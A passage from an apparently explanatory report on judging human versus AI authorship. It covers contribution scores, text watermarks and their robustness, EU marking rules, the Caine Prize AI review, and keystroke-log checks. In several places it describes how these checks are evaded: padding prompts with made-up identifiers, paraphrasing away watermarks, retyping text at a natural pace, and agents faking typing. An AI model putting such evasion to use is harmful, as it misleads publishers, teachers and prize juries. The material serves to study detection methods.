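The bottom row is hard to interpret because someone who only names a subject scores almost one half without having done half the work. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) explains that the score compares the prompt with no instruction at all, but every user has to at least state the task. Only the differences between rows are informative, and the whole range from naming a subject to supplying a full draft covers 36 points out of 100.

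The score also requires the prompt, which a publisher or prize jury rarely has. When the prompt is unavailable, Xie and colleagues estimate a minimum contribution from the text alone as 1 − *b*/*s*, where *s* is the text's average surprisal per token and *b* is a constant set separately for each model, about 0.55 nats for Llama 3.1 8B. A text averaging 1 nat per token gets 0.45, and one averaging 2 nats gets 0.73. The estimate depends only on how predictable the text is, so, like the earliest detectors, it undervalues predictable human writing such as a lease.

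### One article, two scores

Amin and colleagues pointed out that the tests with decreasing detail could not show whether φ measures human contribution or only information. A full draft contains more of both than a title does, so a score that tracked only information would pass. To separate the two, they added information that contributed nothing to the article.

They took requests for a news article based on a title and added eight made-up identifiers, such as the dataset name "Virelia-C22D8" and the protocol code "PX-7A9-A11", with an instruction to include them word for word. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.75, higher than the 0.71 for articles based on a summary. When they rescored the same articles with the identifiers left out of the recorded prompt, the average fell to 0.23, far below the score for naming only a subject.

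Leaving out the identifiers lowered the average score by 51 to 84 points for each of the seven models tested, and the score fell for 2,097 of 2,100 articles. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same articles averaged 85% human with the full prompt and 15% human with only the visible request. A company that logged everything sent to its model would conclude that the person had contributed most of the text, while a teacher who saw only the visible request would conclude that the model had.

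In a stricter version, they appended the identifiers to finished articles and scored each article with the right identifiers in the recorded prompt, with wrong ones of the same form, and with none. The right identifiers raised the average by 32 to 51 points over none and by 16 to 29 points over the wrong ones, and both differences were positive for all 2,100 articles. Part of the gain therefore comes from the form of the added line, and the rest from exact copying. A test on 200 scientific abstracts, with three of the models, had similar results.

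Counting identifiers as the person's contribution may be right for a laboratory protocol, where a code might be the important part, but in a news story about something else a code adds no event, claim or argument. A stronger objection to the concern about padding is that any reader would notice "PX-7A9-A11" in an article about a football club. When Amin and colleagues tried the less conspicuous approach of asking for two particular words, the score rose by only about three points. Padding is therefore a poor way to fool a careful editor, but the same effect could distort scores for honest work that contains many names, figures or quotations.

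### Why rare strings earn credit

This is because φ is a weighted average. Amin and colleagues prove that the φ of a whole text is the average of its parts' φ scores, with each part weighted by its share of the total surprisal rather than by its length or importance.

If an article has 400 nats of surprisal and a score of 0.40, adding a line of identifiers with 100 nats and a score of 0.95 raises the article's score to 0.51 (0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95). The identifiers score high because the prompt contains them, and they make up a fifth of the total surprisal. They can carry so much weight because a random code has several nats of surprisal per token, while fluent machine prose has about one.

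The same arithmetic applies to ordinary writing. Suppose the 2,400 words that the model wrote for Rosa average 1 nat each, and her outline accounts for 40% of their surprisal. Her own 600-word ending has unusual phrasing and averages 3 nats per word. If the record includes the ending as part of her input, the ending gets a score of 1. It has 1,800 of the story's 4,200 nats, or 43%, so φ for the whole story is about 0.66. If she had used more conventional phrasing, at 1.5 nats per word, the ending would have 900 of 3,300 nats, and φ would fall to about 0.56, even though she had written the same number of words and told the same story.

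Padding moves a score towards the padding's own score, so it raises the score most when the person contributed least. In the test on 30 items, appending eight identifiers added 14 points to articles based on a subject or a title and nothing to articles based on a full draft. The estimate that uses no prompt is easier to inflate, because rare strings raise it without appearing in any record. The same identifiers raised it from 0.36 to 0.68.

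Amin and colleagues advise against simply ignoring codes and numbers, because that would also exclude a scientist's real measurements. They recommend reporting which parts of a text received credit, so that a reviewer can judge whether those parts matter.

### When the prompt may also be machine-written

Suppose Ana works out an argument, types it into a chatbot and gets an essay. Ben has a different model produce the same argument, pastes it into the same chatbot and gets the same essay. Their chat logs are identical. If Ana's contribution is 0.8 and Ben's is 0, any method that uses only the log and the essay must give them the same number, which will be off by at least 0.4 for one of them.

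Amin and colleagues prove this in general. For any record, the largest possible error is at least half the difference between the highest and lowest contributions that could have produced it. If a machine could have written the whole prompt, the lowest contribution is 0, so the more the person seems to have contributed, the larger the possible error in a score based on the log. As with the story that a student copied out by hand, the record doesn't show who came up with the words, in this case those of the prompt. A better model would not help, because it could learn which history is more common but not which one occurred.

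The bound concerns the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller. If 95 of every 100 such writers are like Ana, always answering 0.8 gives an average error of only 0.04. That would be accurate enough to estimate how much people contribute across a whole writing platform, but a prize jury relying on it would still give full credit to the five writers in every 100 who had contributed nothing.

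The same error can occur when users are honest. A writing app may add hidden instructions to a prompt or insert passages it found on the web. If the record includes these additions, φ counts them as the person's contribution. The Copyright Office has a similar problem because it relies on applicants to disclose AI-generated material and describe their own contribution.

### Comparing a text with what a model would write anyway

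Sharma and colleagues, at Cornell University, use a baseline that they think is closer to zero effort. Their method, Value Over Language Model (VOLM), takes its name from a baseball statistic that compares a player with the replacement a team could hire cheaply. In writing, the replacement is the text that a model produces from the task description alone, such as a headline or an essay question. VOLM does not need the person's prompt, and unlike IdeaLens it does not need training on labelled examples. It works in five steps:

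1. A model writes a reference text from the task description, at about the same length as the text under examination.
2. The model reduces both texts to lists of facts. Each fact has a subject, a verb and an object, plus any quantity, date or quotation, so that little of the original wording survives.
3. The model writes new versions of both texts from the lists, and calculates how surprising each version is to a model that has only the task description.
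4. A statistical test checks whether the versions of the examined text are more surprising than those of the reference text.
5. If they are, the program deletes some facts from both lists and repeats steps 3 and 4. The score is the share of facts it has deleted when the test no longer finds a difference.

One of the test articles had the headline "Venezuela detains six military, police officials: family members, activists". The program had to delete 70% of the facts before the test stopped finding a difference, so the article scored 0.7. In one of the lists, the deleted facts included the arrest of Miguel Sisco Mora in a parking lot in Guatire. The facts left at the end included Nicolás Maduro's denial that he held political prisoners, which a model might well guess from the headline.

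Sharma and colleagues ran the method on 100 published news articles and on machine versions written from the same headlines. The median score was 0.7 for the human articles and 0 for the machine ones. This is a clear separation, but Llama 3.1 8B both wrote the machine articles and did the scoring, which is the easiest case for the method.

The method has to try many deletions to find the most surprising facts. A second version, which needs less computation, deletes facts from the end of the list. The rankings from the two versions agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.27, where 1 is complete agreement). The Venezuela article scored 1.0 on the second version.

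The researchers tested VOLM on reworded text by having the model reduce human articles to bullet points and write them up again, or translate them into German or Korean and back. As a group, the reworded articles got almost the same results as the originals. A reviewer who dictated her criticisms in Korean and had a model translate them should therefore still get credit for them, whereas a prose detector would probably flag the review.

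The method did less well with machine text from other sources. In comparisons of whole groups of articles, the human ones scored 1.0, articles by the Chinese model Qwen3 8B scored 0.5, and Llama articles reworded by a paraphrasing program scored 0.6. These group scores are not comparable with the scores of single articles, but both machine groups should have scored well below the middle of the scale, because people had contributed at most a headline. Some of the gap arises because the lists of facts keep traces of the original text's style. Stricter rules for writing the lists cut the difference between ordinary and paraphrased Llama text by about 39%. An evaluator who did not know which model a writer had used would still have trouble interpreting a score of 0.5.

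The evidence on other kinds of writing is thinner. For 200 peer reviews from a 2023 machine-learning conference, the task description included the entire paper under review. The researchers shortened each review instead of listing its facts. This cruder method mainly separated Llama's own reviews from all the others, which does not show that VOLM can tell a person's criticisms from those of a different model. The method had the same problem with 200 school essays. When the researchers used lists of facts, the essays' scores followed the same order as the news articles', with Qwen's again between Llama's and the students'. The students' essays scored lower than the journalists' articles, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to students using fewer little-known facts.

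A low score does not mean a machine supplied the ideas. A student who thinks of the three most obvious arguments for school uniforms without help has contributed all of them but will score close to 0. A reviewer who finds a flaw that a model would also have found gets no credit for it. Sharma and colleagues say nobody should use the score to prove authorship or penalise anyone. They also warn that a text on a subject the model knows little about may score differently for reasons unrelated to its originality.

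A high score does not show that a person supplied the content either. Pasting a press release into a chatbot gives the article facts that no model could guess from the headline, and VOLM can't distinguish that user from a reporter who spent a week collecting them. Invented facts may raise the score as much as real ones, because the lists deliberately preserve names, numbers and quotations, so made-up details would pass into the new versions and make them more surprising. The experiments included paraphrased machine text but not machine text full of made-up details, the obvious counterpart to the padding test.

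Nobody has yet tested VOLM on fiction, where it would be harder to apply. A headline is a natural task description for a news article, but a novel has no equivalent. "Write a horror novel" would leave nearly every event unpredictable, while the back-cover blurb would reveal much of the plot, so the same book could get very different scores depending on the description used. The facts in a story are also invented, so a model told to make up bizarre events might score higher than a person who carefully wrote a traditional ghost story.

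### Choosing, rejecting, arranging and revising

Suppose a writer has a model produce eight versions of a story, reads them all and publishes the best. The value of φ depends only on the prompt and the published text, so it would be the same if the model had produced that version first and she had published it without reading it.

Counting her choice between whole drafts would make little difference to the calculation, although that choice may determine whether the story is any good. Choosing one of eight equally likely drafts adds 3 bits of information, and choosing one of a thousand adds about 10. A 3,000-word story carries thousands of bits, even at 1 nat per word. If she instead chose among eight versions of every sentence, her choices would add 600 bits over a 200-sentence story.

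The Copyright Office draws a similar line for different reasons. It does not consider choosing a single output a creative act, but it accepts that tools for selecting and regenerating individual parts of an image can give a person enough control. Each use must still meet the ordinary test of originality.

Rejected material is even harder to count because it leaves nothing in the text. Machine stories often end by explaining their theme, and a writer who cuts that explanation may improve the story more than any sentence she could add. Neither score counts this cut, and neither does the ratio of typed to pasted words that some tools compute from writing logs.

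φ also excludes revisions made after the model has finished, unless someone adds them to the record of what the person supplied. Revisions in that record are weighted by how surprising they are, so an unusual adjective could count for more than a plain sentence that makes a character's decision believable.

Arrangement matters most in fiction, and VOLM's lists of facts would probably lose much of it. Rosa might reveal on the first page that the customs officer is the smuggler's brother, or wait until the boat is searched. The two lists would contain the same facts in a different order, and the model would then write its own versions from them, with its own pacing and emphasis. Rosa's two stories could easily get the same score, even though readers would know why the officer hesitates throughout one and learn it only at the end of the other.

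## Watermarks and origin labels

The methods described so far examine finished text. The company that runs a model can instead mark the text as the model writes it. A text *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but anyone with the right key can test for it. Image and sound files can also carry hidden marks, as well as a signed label that records their origin.

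### A secret list for every word

One of the best-known designs comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Each time the model is about to choose a token, the program takes four steps:

1. It combines a secret key with the previous token to get a number, and uses that number to start a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of the vocabulary, called γ, such as a quarter.
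3. It raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount, δ.
4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

Setting δ to 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If the model gives "grey" a 40% chance of coming next, and "grey" is green while all the alternatives are red, its chance rises to 83%. Where only one word makes sense, the adjustment does almost nothing. After "Barack", a model might give "Obama" a 99.9% chance, and would still choose it more than 99% of the time if "Obama" were red and every alternative green. Because the lists change with the previous token, "grey" may be green after one word and red after another, so the model does not overuse it.

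To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens, without needing the model itself. A writer who does not know the lists will hit green by chance about γ of the time. With *g* green tokens out of *T*, the test statistic is

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the excess of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. If a text of 200 tokens has 80 green ones and γ is 0.25, the expected number is 50 and the typical deviation is about 6.1, so *z* is 30/6.1, or about 4.9. Chance would produce a value that high in about one in two million texts. A text of 50 tokens with the same 40% share of green has a *z* of only about 2.4, which chance would produce in about one in 140 texts.

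Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when *z* is above 4, which gives a false positive rate of about one in 30,000. They tested the method with a γ of 0.5 on 500 passages of 200 tokens that a small model wrote from news prompts, and it caught 98.4% of them. In most of the missed passages, the model had few plausible choices for the next word, often because it was reciting memorised human text.

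The false positive rate depends on the random lists rather than on samples of human writing, which removes one of the main objections to detection software. A student who naturally writes like a chatbot is no more likely than anyone else to use words from the green list. Total variation distance still limits detection, but the operator has deliberately moved the model's output away from human writing, in a direction that only someone with the key can detect.

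The one-in-30,000 figure is still an approximation. A human text that repeats a green pair of words many times can reach a high count, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair only once. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) compared the *z* values of 4,000 unmarked machine texts with the bell curve the formula assumes, and found that the widest gaps were five to seven percentage points. Anyone using a mark as proof should therefore also measure the false positive rate on real unmarked text.

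### SynthID-Text

Raising the scores of green words changes the model's probabilities, which can make the prose slightly worse. According to Nature Asia, SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, has a "non-distorting" mode that preserves quality and a "distorting" mode that gives up a little quality for a stronger watermark.

In the non-distorting mode, the key replaces the source of randomness in choosing the next word. The program draws candidate words from the model's probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament. In a simplified version with one round, it draws two candidates and scores each one 0 or 1 using the key and the last few words. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the program breaks ties at random.

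Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely. Half the time the program draws the same word twice, and the winner has a 50% chance of scoring 1. Otherwise it draws both words, and the winner has a 75% chance of scoring 1, because it scores 0 only if both words do. Overall, 62.5% of the chosen words score 1, compared with 50% in unmarked text. Each word still appears about half the time across many sentences, because the key is equally likely to give either one the higher score. The real method uses many rounds, which strengthens the mark.

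Google tested the non-distorting mode on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that users gave marked and unmarked answers similar numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down, and that raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Some critics still objected in August 2026 that any influence on word choice must harm the writing. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts.

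Google uses SynthID on most of the text, images, audio and video that its models generate, according to Information Age. Claude's watermark uses a version of the same method with Anthropic's own key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models with the watermark as of early December 2026. The watermark applies worldwide because the company has no lasting way to limit it to one region. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

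*OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI announced a watermark for text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but only in the EU, and that companies that build on its models can opt in. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

### What rewriting does to a mark

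OpenAI's own tests support that description. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that at a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after someone changed a quarter of the words. Even for unedited text, a flag at that setting is weaker evidence than one from the best detection software. If the model had written 1% of the stories in a pool, fewer than half of the flagged stories would be its work.

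Editing a word can also weaken the mark on the words after it, because each word's score depends on the words before it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that a mark survives editing better when the program looks back at fewer tokens. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random and the program looks back at one, a token keeps its mark only if both it and the token before it survive, which happens 56% of the time. If the program looks back at four, all five must survive, which happens 24% of the time. In the 200-token example, *z* would fall from 4.9 to about 2.8 when looking back at one token and to about 1.2 when looking back at four. However, looking back further reduces false alarms from repeated phrases, because longer sequences recur less often.

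Watermarks are harder to remove from longer texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a strict version of their scheme, in which the model never uses a red word. They suppose that an attacker who knows the key changes 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text as damagingly as possible. Each change can turn two tokens red, which leaves 600 green tokens, compared with 500 expected by chance, and *z* is still about 6.3. An attacker without the key would do much less harm, leaving *z* at about 19. Deployed watermarks start out weaker than this strict version, so these figures are a best case for detection. Jonas Geiping, one of the scheme's inventors, told Search Engine Journal that paraphrasing can remove a watermark, but that light paraphrasing is not enough for a long document.

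### What a mark shows about a writer

Claude's mark in a manuscript is good evidence that Claude processed some of it, but does not show what Claude was asked to do. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own releases could produce marked documents. Anthropic expects that correcting only grammar and punctuation will leave too few of Claude's choices to detect, whereas a translation carries the mark throughout because Claude chose every word.

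A watermark test can provide evidence only about where the wording came from. If Rosa had written her smuggling story in Spanish and Claude had translated it, the test could not distinguish the result from a story Claude invented. Her friend's story would carry no watermark because he wrote it in his own words, even though most of the ideas came from a model.

A watermark can help locate the machine's words in a mixed text, since the test works on any long enough stretch. In one version of Rosa's story, a model wrote 2,400 words and she wrote the last 600. If 40% of the model's words are green, as in the earlier example, and each word counts as one token, *z* would be about 15 for the whole story and close to 0 for her ending. A publisher with access to the test could check her account of who wrote which scenes.

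A clean result is much less informative. By OpenAI's figures, it cuts the odds that a text is unedited ChatGPT output to about a fifth, but it barely changes the odds for ChatGPT text with a quarter of its words changed. Each company also has its own key, so a test for Claude's mark cannot detect text from Gemini or ChatGPT. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers control the program that picks the words, so they can leave the watermark out. Older texts have no mark either, so a check for Claude's watermark could not have settled the dispute over *Shy Girl*, a novel that came out well before Anthropic introduced one.

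An honest writer cannot prove innocence by showing that a text has no watermark, because a dishonest one can choose a tool that leaves none. Watermarks are most likely to catch people who paste in a chatbot's answer with few changes, and detection software already identifies that kind of text well. A watermark can still confirm a detector's result independently, because the watermark test does not rely on the habits of style that detectors look for.

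Few people can run these tests yet. Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, journalists, researchers, educational organisations and some others, but that list does not clearly cover literary prizes. OpenAI is starting with researchers. Publishers and juries will mostly have to wait or ask someone who has access.

### Images and music

An image has far more room for a watermark than a sentence does. A program can slightly alter thousands of pixels without a visible difference, but it cannot slightly alter a word. It can also add the mark after the image is finished, while a text watermark has to be added as the model writes, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) explains.

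Image files can also carry a *content credential*, a signed note in the file's metadata that follows the open standard C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity). The company or device that makes the file computes a short fingerprint of its contents and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if the file's contents are altered, they no longer match the fingerprint. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use the same standard, so a credential can support a claim that a photograph came from a camera, whereas a text watermark cannot show that a person wrote something.

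Credentials are easy to lose, however, because a screenshot or a change of file format can strip the metadata. OpenAI therefore also adds SynthID watermarks to images, since these can survive when the metadata does not, and is extending this approach to audio. Anyone can check a file for both signals on OpenAI's website, whereas its test for text is not public. Anthropic attaches credentials to picture files that Claude makes or processes, and offers a free checker for them. As with text, the credential shows only that Claude was involved, so an illustrator's own drawing could carry one if she had Claude convert it to another format.

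Music can also carry signs of its origin without a deliberate label. Programs that generate sound often build the waveform by repeatedly expanding a compressed version of it, which can leave faint, regular peaks in the frequency spectrum. Software can look for these peaks even if listeners hear nothing odd, and they come from the way the sound was generated rather than from the quality of the song.

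The streaming service Deezer labels fully AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. Deezer (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that it receives nearly 90,000 of these tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They account for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent.

Around half of the uploads are machine-made, so a flag on a track is far more likely to be right than a flag on a prize entry would be at the same error rates. Deezer's category is also easier to define than "AI-generated" writing because it covers only tracks that are entirely machine-made. It excludes a song whose singer wrote the melody and had a program generate the backing, and listeners can't learn from the label how much of such a song is the singer's own work.

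### The European marking duty

Companies marked little text until European law required it. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act makes providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format so that they can be detected as artificial. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, as quoted in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. Systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input are exempt.

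The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the rules also cover providers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. It lists source code and short sequences of letters or numbers among the exceptions. Most short poems will probably escape marking too, because the voluntary code of practice sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, for text. Companies that sign the code, summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), commit to using both signed metadata and hidden watermarks. About 190 organisations have signed, according to Anthropic.

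Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt. Its only change to these duties, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, was to give providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output. That extension has expired. Providers that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement. Nobody has to go back and label content from before August.

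The Act requires much less of the people who publish AI text. Under Article 50(4), those who use AI professionally have to disclose machine-generated text only when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then they are exempt if a person has reviewed the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper column like Druckenmiller's would probably qualify for the exemption, because the paper's editors control and answer for what it prints. The rule would not normally cover a novel, so a novelist in Paris can publish a chatbot's prose without telling readers. The chatbot's provider has to mark that prose, but readers have no way to check for the mark themselves.

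## Drafts, logs and interviews as evidence of authorship

Testing the text alone cannot show whether a student retyped a chatbot's story or pasted it. A *process record*, evidence of how someone made a work, sometimes can. If a log shows 3,000 words added in one second, the student pasted them. Six changes to the opening sentence over an evening suggest that someone was thinking about it. A record may also show who proposed the ending.

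Process records differ mainly in how hard they are to fake. A false declaration takes no effort, a fake set of dated drafts takes some work, and fake correspondence needs the recipient's cooperation. Detailed typing logs, interviews and supervised writing are generally even harder to fake.

### The author's word

Authors who wrote their own work will deny that a model wrote it, but so will most authors who are hiding their use of one. Suppose 99% of the first group and 90% of the second deny it. The first group is then only 1.1 times as likely to do so, and a denial barely changes the odds. The Commonwealth Foundation still relied partly on denials when it defended Jamir Nazir's award. According to Lovelace's *Story award rejects claim winner used AI, despite mounting evidence*, it said all five regional winners had "personally stated that no AI" had been used.

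An admission is much stronger evidence, because few authors would falsely claim to have used a model. Authors' willingness to admit it seems to depend on what they stand to lose. In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, none of the self-published Amazon novels with substantial AI text disclosed it. The Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, a Japanese prize that allows AI, received 2,107 entries for 2026, and its organisers counted 491 (23%) as partly AI-created. According to *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of prizes won by such works, three of the four winners in the general division had used AI somewhere in the process.

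That count covers very different kinds of use. In the top prizewinner, *Genome Tower*, AI apparently supplied only the name of a fictional disease. For *Erinnerung*, another winner, ChatGPT produced the initial material, and Rino Takinouchi then corrected its logic, changed the ending and added new scientific content. Authors may also misjudge their own use. Rie Kudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024, first guessed that about 5% of her 143-page novel involved ChatGPT, or about seven pages, but later put it at about one page.

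Certification schemes give a declaration some legal weight. Under the Authors Guild's Human Authored scheme, launched in 2025, an author can put a mark on a book after attesting that a person wrote the text, apart from minor uses of AI such as spell-checking. A false attestation could have consequences for the author, but the mark gives readers no new evidence about how the book was written. AI detectors would not be a safe substitute. The Guild, quoted by NPR, warns against relying on them alone to accuse a writer because "even the best are not always accurate".

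### The Caine Prize review

The fullest public example of an investigation based on drafts concerns the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing. Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean, won it in October with "The Blue Fighter", a story The Shallow Tales Review had published in 2025.

Within days The Atlantic ran an article by the novelist Vauhini Vara headlined "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI". *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Pangram had flagged the whole story except for an excerpt from another writer's poem. Vara had two comparisons to support the flag. The program had rated all 25 earlier winners fully human. She also ran Kundizeza's other writing through it, as Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn’t It?* (2026) recounts, which could show whether it flags his ordinary style.

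Kundizeza denied using AI. In response to the suggestion that the story differed from his earlier work, he said that writers do not work from a single template and can improve a great deal in five or more years. A change of style over such a gap is weak evidence of AI use, since it could also come from improvement.

Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize, told Vara that she wanted "proof that does not come from a machine" and would begin by presuming that Kundizeza was honest. Susi Owusu, the prize's interim director, led the review, which opened on 11 October and took a month. The reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine, and an independent digital forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts.

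The trustees announced the result of the review on the Caine Prize's *Press* page on 11 November. Kundizeza had created four Word documents before the final submission, representing "up to 27 hours of writing/editing". He began with the idea in April 2025 and finished in June, after much communication with the South African poet Vangile Gantsho, who had inspired the story. Her poem describes her father's obsession with building fish tanks, according to allAfrica's *Author Simbarashe Kundizeza Cleared of AI Allegations* (2026). The author and the magazine also supplied documents showing how the story developed. The review found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, so the award stood, and the board considers the matter closed.

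The prize also changed its rules for 2027. Publishers must submit an AI declaration with every story, and shortlisted writers must each submit one too. Judges will get guidance on raising concerns, and the prize will publish its procedure for reviewing them. Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) reports that the new policy excludes AI-generated text even if a person has rewritten it, allows grammar and spelling tools, and requires the writer's consent before anyone runs a detector on a story. The policy also bars AI-translated stories. If Rosa wrote her smuggling story in Spanish and had a model translate it into English, she could not enter it, even though all the ideas and the Spanish sentences would be hers.

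### Weighing the flag against the drafts

Kundizeza himself acknowledges that some readers still trust the flag more than the review. Likelihood ratios help show what the two sides disagree about.

Suppose 5% of the stories that win such prizes are machine-written, so the odds of machine writing before any test are 1 to 19. With the 97% detection rate and 0.5% false positive rate from the earlier prize example, a flag raises the odds to about 10 to 1. Now suppose 80% of honest authors could produce a record like Kundizeza's and 10% of dishonest ones could fake it. The record is then eight times as likely if the author wrote the story as if a model did, which lowers the odds to about 1.3 to 1, or a 56% chance of machine writing. If only 2% of dishonest authors could fake it, the ratio would be 40 and the chance would fall to 20%.

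The table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates.

| False positive rate for stories of this kind | Chance of machine writing after the flag alone | With a record 8 times as likely from a human author | With a record 40 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 98% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 91% | 56% | 20% |
| 2% | 72% | 24% | 6% |

Only the 97%, 0.01% and 0.5% are based on measurements, while the starting 5%, the 2% and both ratios for the drafts are guesses. The results range from 6% to 98%, too widely to support a conclusion about Kundizeza. They depend mostly on how often Pangram wrongly flags literary stories by writers like him, which nobody has measured directly. The 25 earlier winners are too few to rule out even the 2% rate.

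The published details make it hard to judge how strong the drafts are as evidence. The trustees did not describe how the four drafts differ, so the files could be successive stages of the story, with scenes added or cut and sentences improved, or nearly identical copies. If the 27 hours come from Word's own counter, they measure how long the files were open, which would explain the words "up to". The messages to Gantsho are good evidence of where the idea came from, because she has her own copies. They are much weaker evidence of who wrote the prose, since a person can take an idea from a poem and then ask a model to write the story.

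The flag could also be correct even if the drafts are genuine. A writer may spend two months drafting a story and then have a model rework the sentences, and Pangram often flags text that a model has only polished. Kundizeza says he did not do this, and the review found no sign of it. An investigator could test for it by running a detector on each draft, because a story that a model reworked late should score as human at first and as machine-written only at the end. The prize chose not to use detection software. Letting the award stand was reasonable when the only evidence against it was a detector score and a comparison of styles, but outsiders cannot check Wakatama's statement that the evidence is clear.

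Metadata is better evidence of AI use than of its absence. An outside analysis found AI tags in Thélyson Orélien's drafts, which showed that some AI tool had processed the files. Finding no tags would have proved little, because a writer can retype a chatbot's text into a new document.

### Composing and copying out

Keystroke logs can help distinguish composing a text from retyping a finished one. People who compose as they type stop to plan, write in bursts and go back to change things. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Crossley and colleagues that separated authentic from transcribed essays with 99% accuracy. The transcribers, who had nothing to plan, typed in long unbroken stretches, paused briefly and revised little. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) gives similar figures for exams, with over 95% accuracy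 in a controlled experiment and over 90% in large-scale assessments.

Writers tend to pause before a difficult phrase because they have to think of it, whereas copyists only have to read it. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, measures this tendency as the correlation between the complexity of each piece of text, for example its surprisal, and how long the typist paused before it. The correlation is typically between 0.35 and 0.55 for people composing and below 0.15 for people transcribing.

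Condrey works for Writerslogic, which has an interest in this method, and the reported accuracy is modest. In a test on typing data from 4,971 essay writers, a classifier using seven timing features reached an AUROC of 0.83 against four kinds of cheating, from plain pasting to expert forgery of the timing. Condrey argues that pauses matched to content are harder to forge than typing rhythm alone, which earlier attacks imitated almost perfectly. This advantage may not last, because a program that can calculate each word's surprisal could also use it to time fake pauses.

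Pasting is easier to detect. Davalos and Zhang analysed 1,447 recorded sessions in which 63 writers composed stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3. No public dataset includes writers who paste in a whole text and touch it up, so they simulated 400 such sessions. A rule that flagged any session with a single burst of more than 511 characters caught 97% of the simulated sessions and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real ones. A classifier that also used pauses and deletions misjudged one of the 1,447 real sessions. When the text was pasted in smaller chunks, the method still caught 82.5% of the simulated sessions, but Davalos and Zhang concede that someone who retyped the text at a natural pace would escape any test based on timing alone.

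The classifier was much worse at distinguishing writers who accepted many suggestions from those who accepted hardly any. The suggestions came in short pieces that the writers looked at before moving on, so the sessions resembled ordinary writing. Yet the writers kept about 93% of the AI's characters in the final text. A person can therefore accept a lot of AI text, one phrase at a time, without producing a suspicious timeline.

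Innocent writers can trigger a flag by drafting in another program, dictating, working offline or pasting in a template. Davalos and Zhang therefore think a flag should only start a conversation, in which the student and teacher look at the timeline together.

### Tools that keep the record

Several companies now sell tools that keep such records for ordinary writers. Grammarly Authorship records whether each part of a text was typed, pasted or AI-assisted, and produces a replay and a report that the writer can share. Turnitin Clarity gives students a place to write under their teacher's rules on AI and reports on their writing process to the teacher. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these products and five others with its own platform, based on the companies' public documentation. Among these products, GPTZero's browser extension logs typing in Google Docs but still judges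 AI use by scanning the finished text.

When a writer finishes a piece on Humanly, the platform issues a certificate with a log, a replay, the rules that applied, and statistics on typed, pasted and AI-assisted text. A digital signature lets readers check that nobody has altered the signed parts since. The record covers only what happened on the platform, so a writer could type in a story from a chatbot on her phone and still receive a valid certificate.

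Some AI agents can now operate a computer's keyboard and mouse, so they can also do the typing. Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex complete writing tasks this way and trained a program to recognise automated typing from its rhythm and editing. According to their documentation, none of the seven rival products offers such a check. Like any detector, the program will need retraining as agents type more like people.

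### Two ratios from a writing log

A full log makes it possible to calculate a person's share of the words. Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *NIRVANA*, had 77 American university students write an essay on automation in an editor with ChatGPT built in. The editor recorded every keystroke, paste and query. From the log, the researchers counted four quantities:

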